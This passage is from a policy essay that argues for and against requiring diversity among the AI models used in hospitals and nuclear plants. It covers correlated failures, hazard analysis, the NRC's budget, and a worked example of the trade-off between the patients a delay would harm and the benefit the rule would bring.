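The main argument for requiring diversity is that each buyer suffers only part of the harm from a shared failure. The most popular model may be the best choice for a hospital's own patients, but the more hospitals choose it, the worse the harm if it fails everywhere, and no single hospital has much reason to take this into account. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that waiting for better models may not give buyers the diversity they need.

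The NRC's software policy rests partly on ignorance about failure rates, which is also a reason to make diversity mandatory for AI. The Nuclear Energy Institute prefers hazard analysis for reactors, but this may not be an adequate substitute for diversity in AI. NCC Group considers hazard analysis very difficult for current AI, because developers generally do not specify the expected behavior and nobody can follow how the model reaches its decisions. The company recommends analyzing the whole system first, which would help find dangerous situations but would not show that the model will avoid them.

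In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the analyst Stephen Saunders called the NRC's reliance on its existing framework a category error, because AI learns, changes and fails differently from ordinary software. He argued for safety-critical regulation of safety-critical AI but did not propose a diversity rule. He also described a plan to cut the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 percent and eliminate nearly 200 positions. Even a well-written rule would achieve little if the NRC had too few engineers to question the documented reasons it received.

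The argument against making diversity mandatory is strongest if the rule requires a second model. Many buyers would comply as cheaply as possible by adding another company's product, much as some nuclear plant owners relied on human diversity. In the hospital example, the second model would still repeat 300 of the 500 errors, and managers might use it to justify cutting the nurses' checks.

Under a numerical limit on similarity, two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, because measured similarity depends heavily on whether researchers adjust for the difficulty of the questions. A limit on how many dangerous cases both systems miss would be harder to dispute and closer to what matters to patients.

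Delay could also do more harm than the rule prevents. Suppose that before it had AI, the hospital relied on attentive nurses and the score, and missed 1,000 deteriorating patients a year. With the AI but no rule, it abandons the score, the nurses skip half their checks, and it misses 300 a year. With the rule, it misses 50, which is 250 fewer. But if the assessment delays the AI by a year, the hospital misses 700 more patients than it would have without the rule, which cancels almost three years of the benefit.

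A regulator could avoid most of that loss by letting the hospital start using the AI at once if it keeps the score and the nurses' full schedule of checks. The hospital would then have to justify removing a safeguard, instead of justifying the AI before its first use. Similarly, when an AI component's reliability is very uncertain, ONR considers it prudent for nuclear sites to begin with strict controls and relax some of them once experience shows they are unnecessary.
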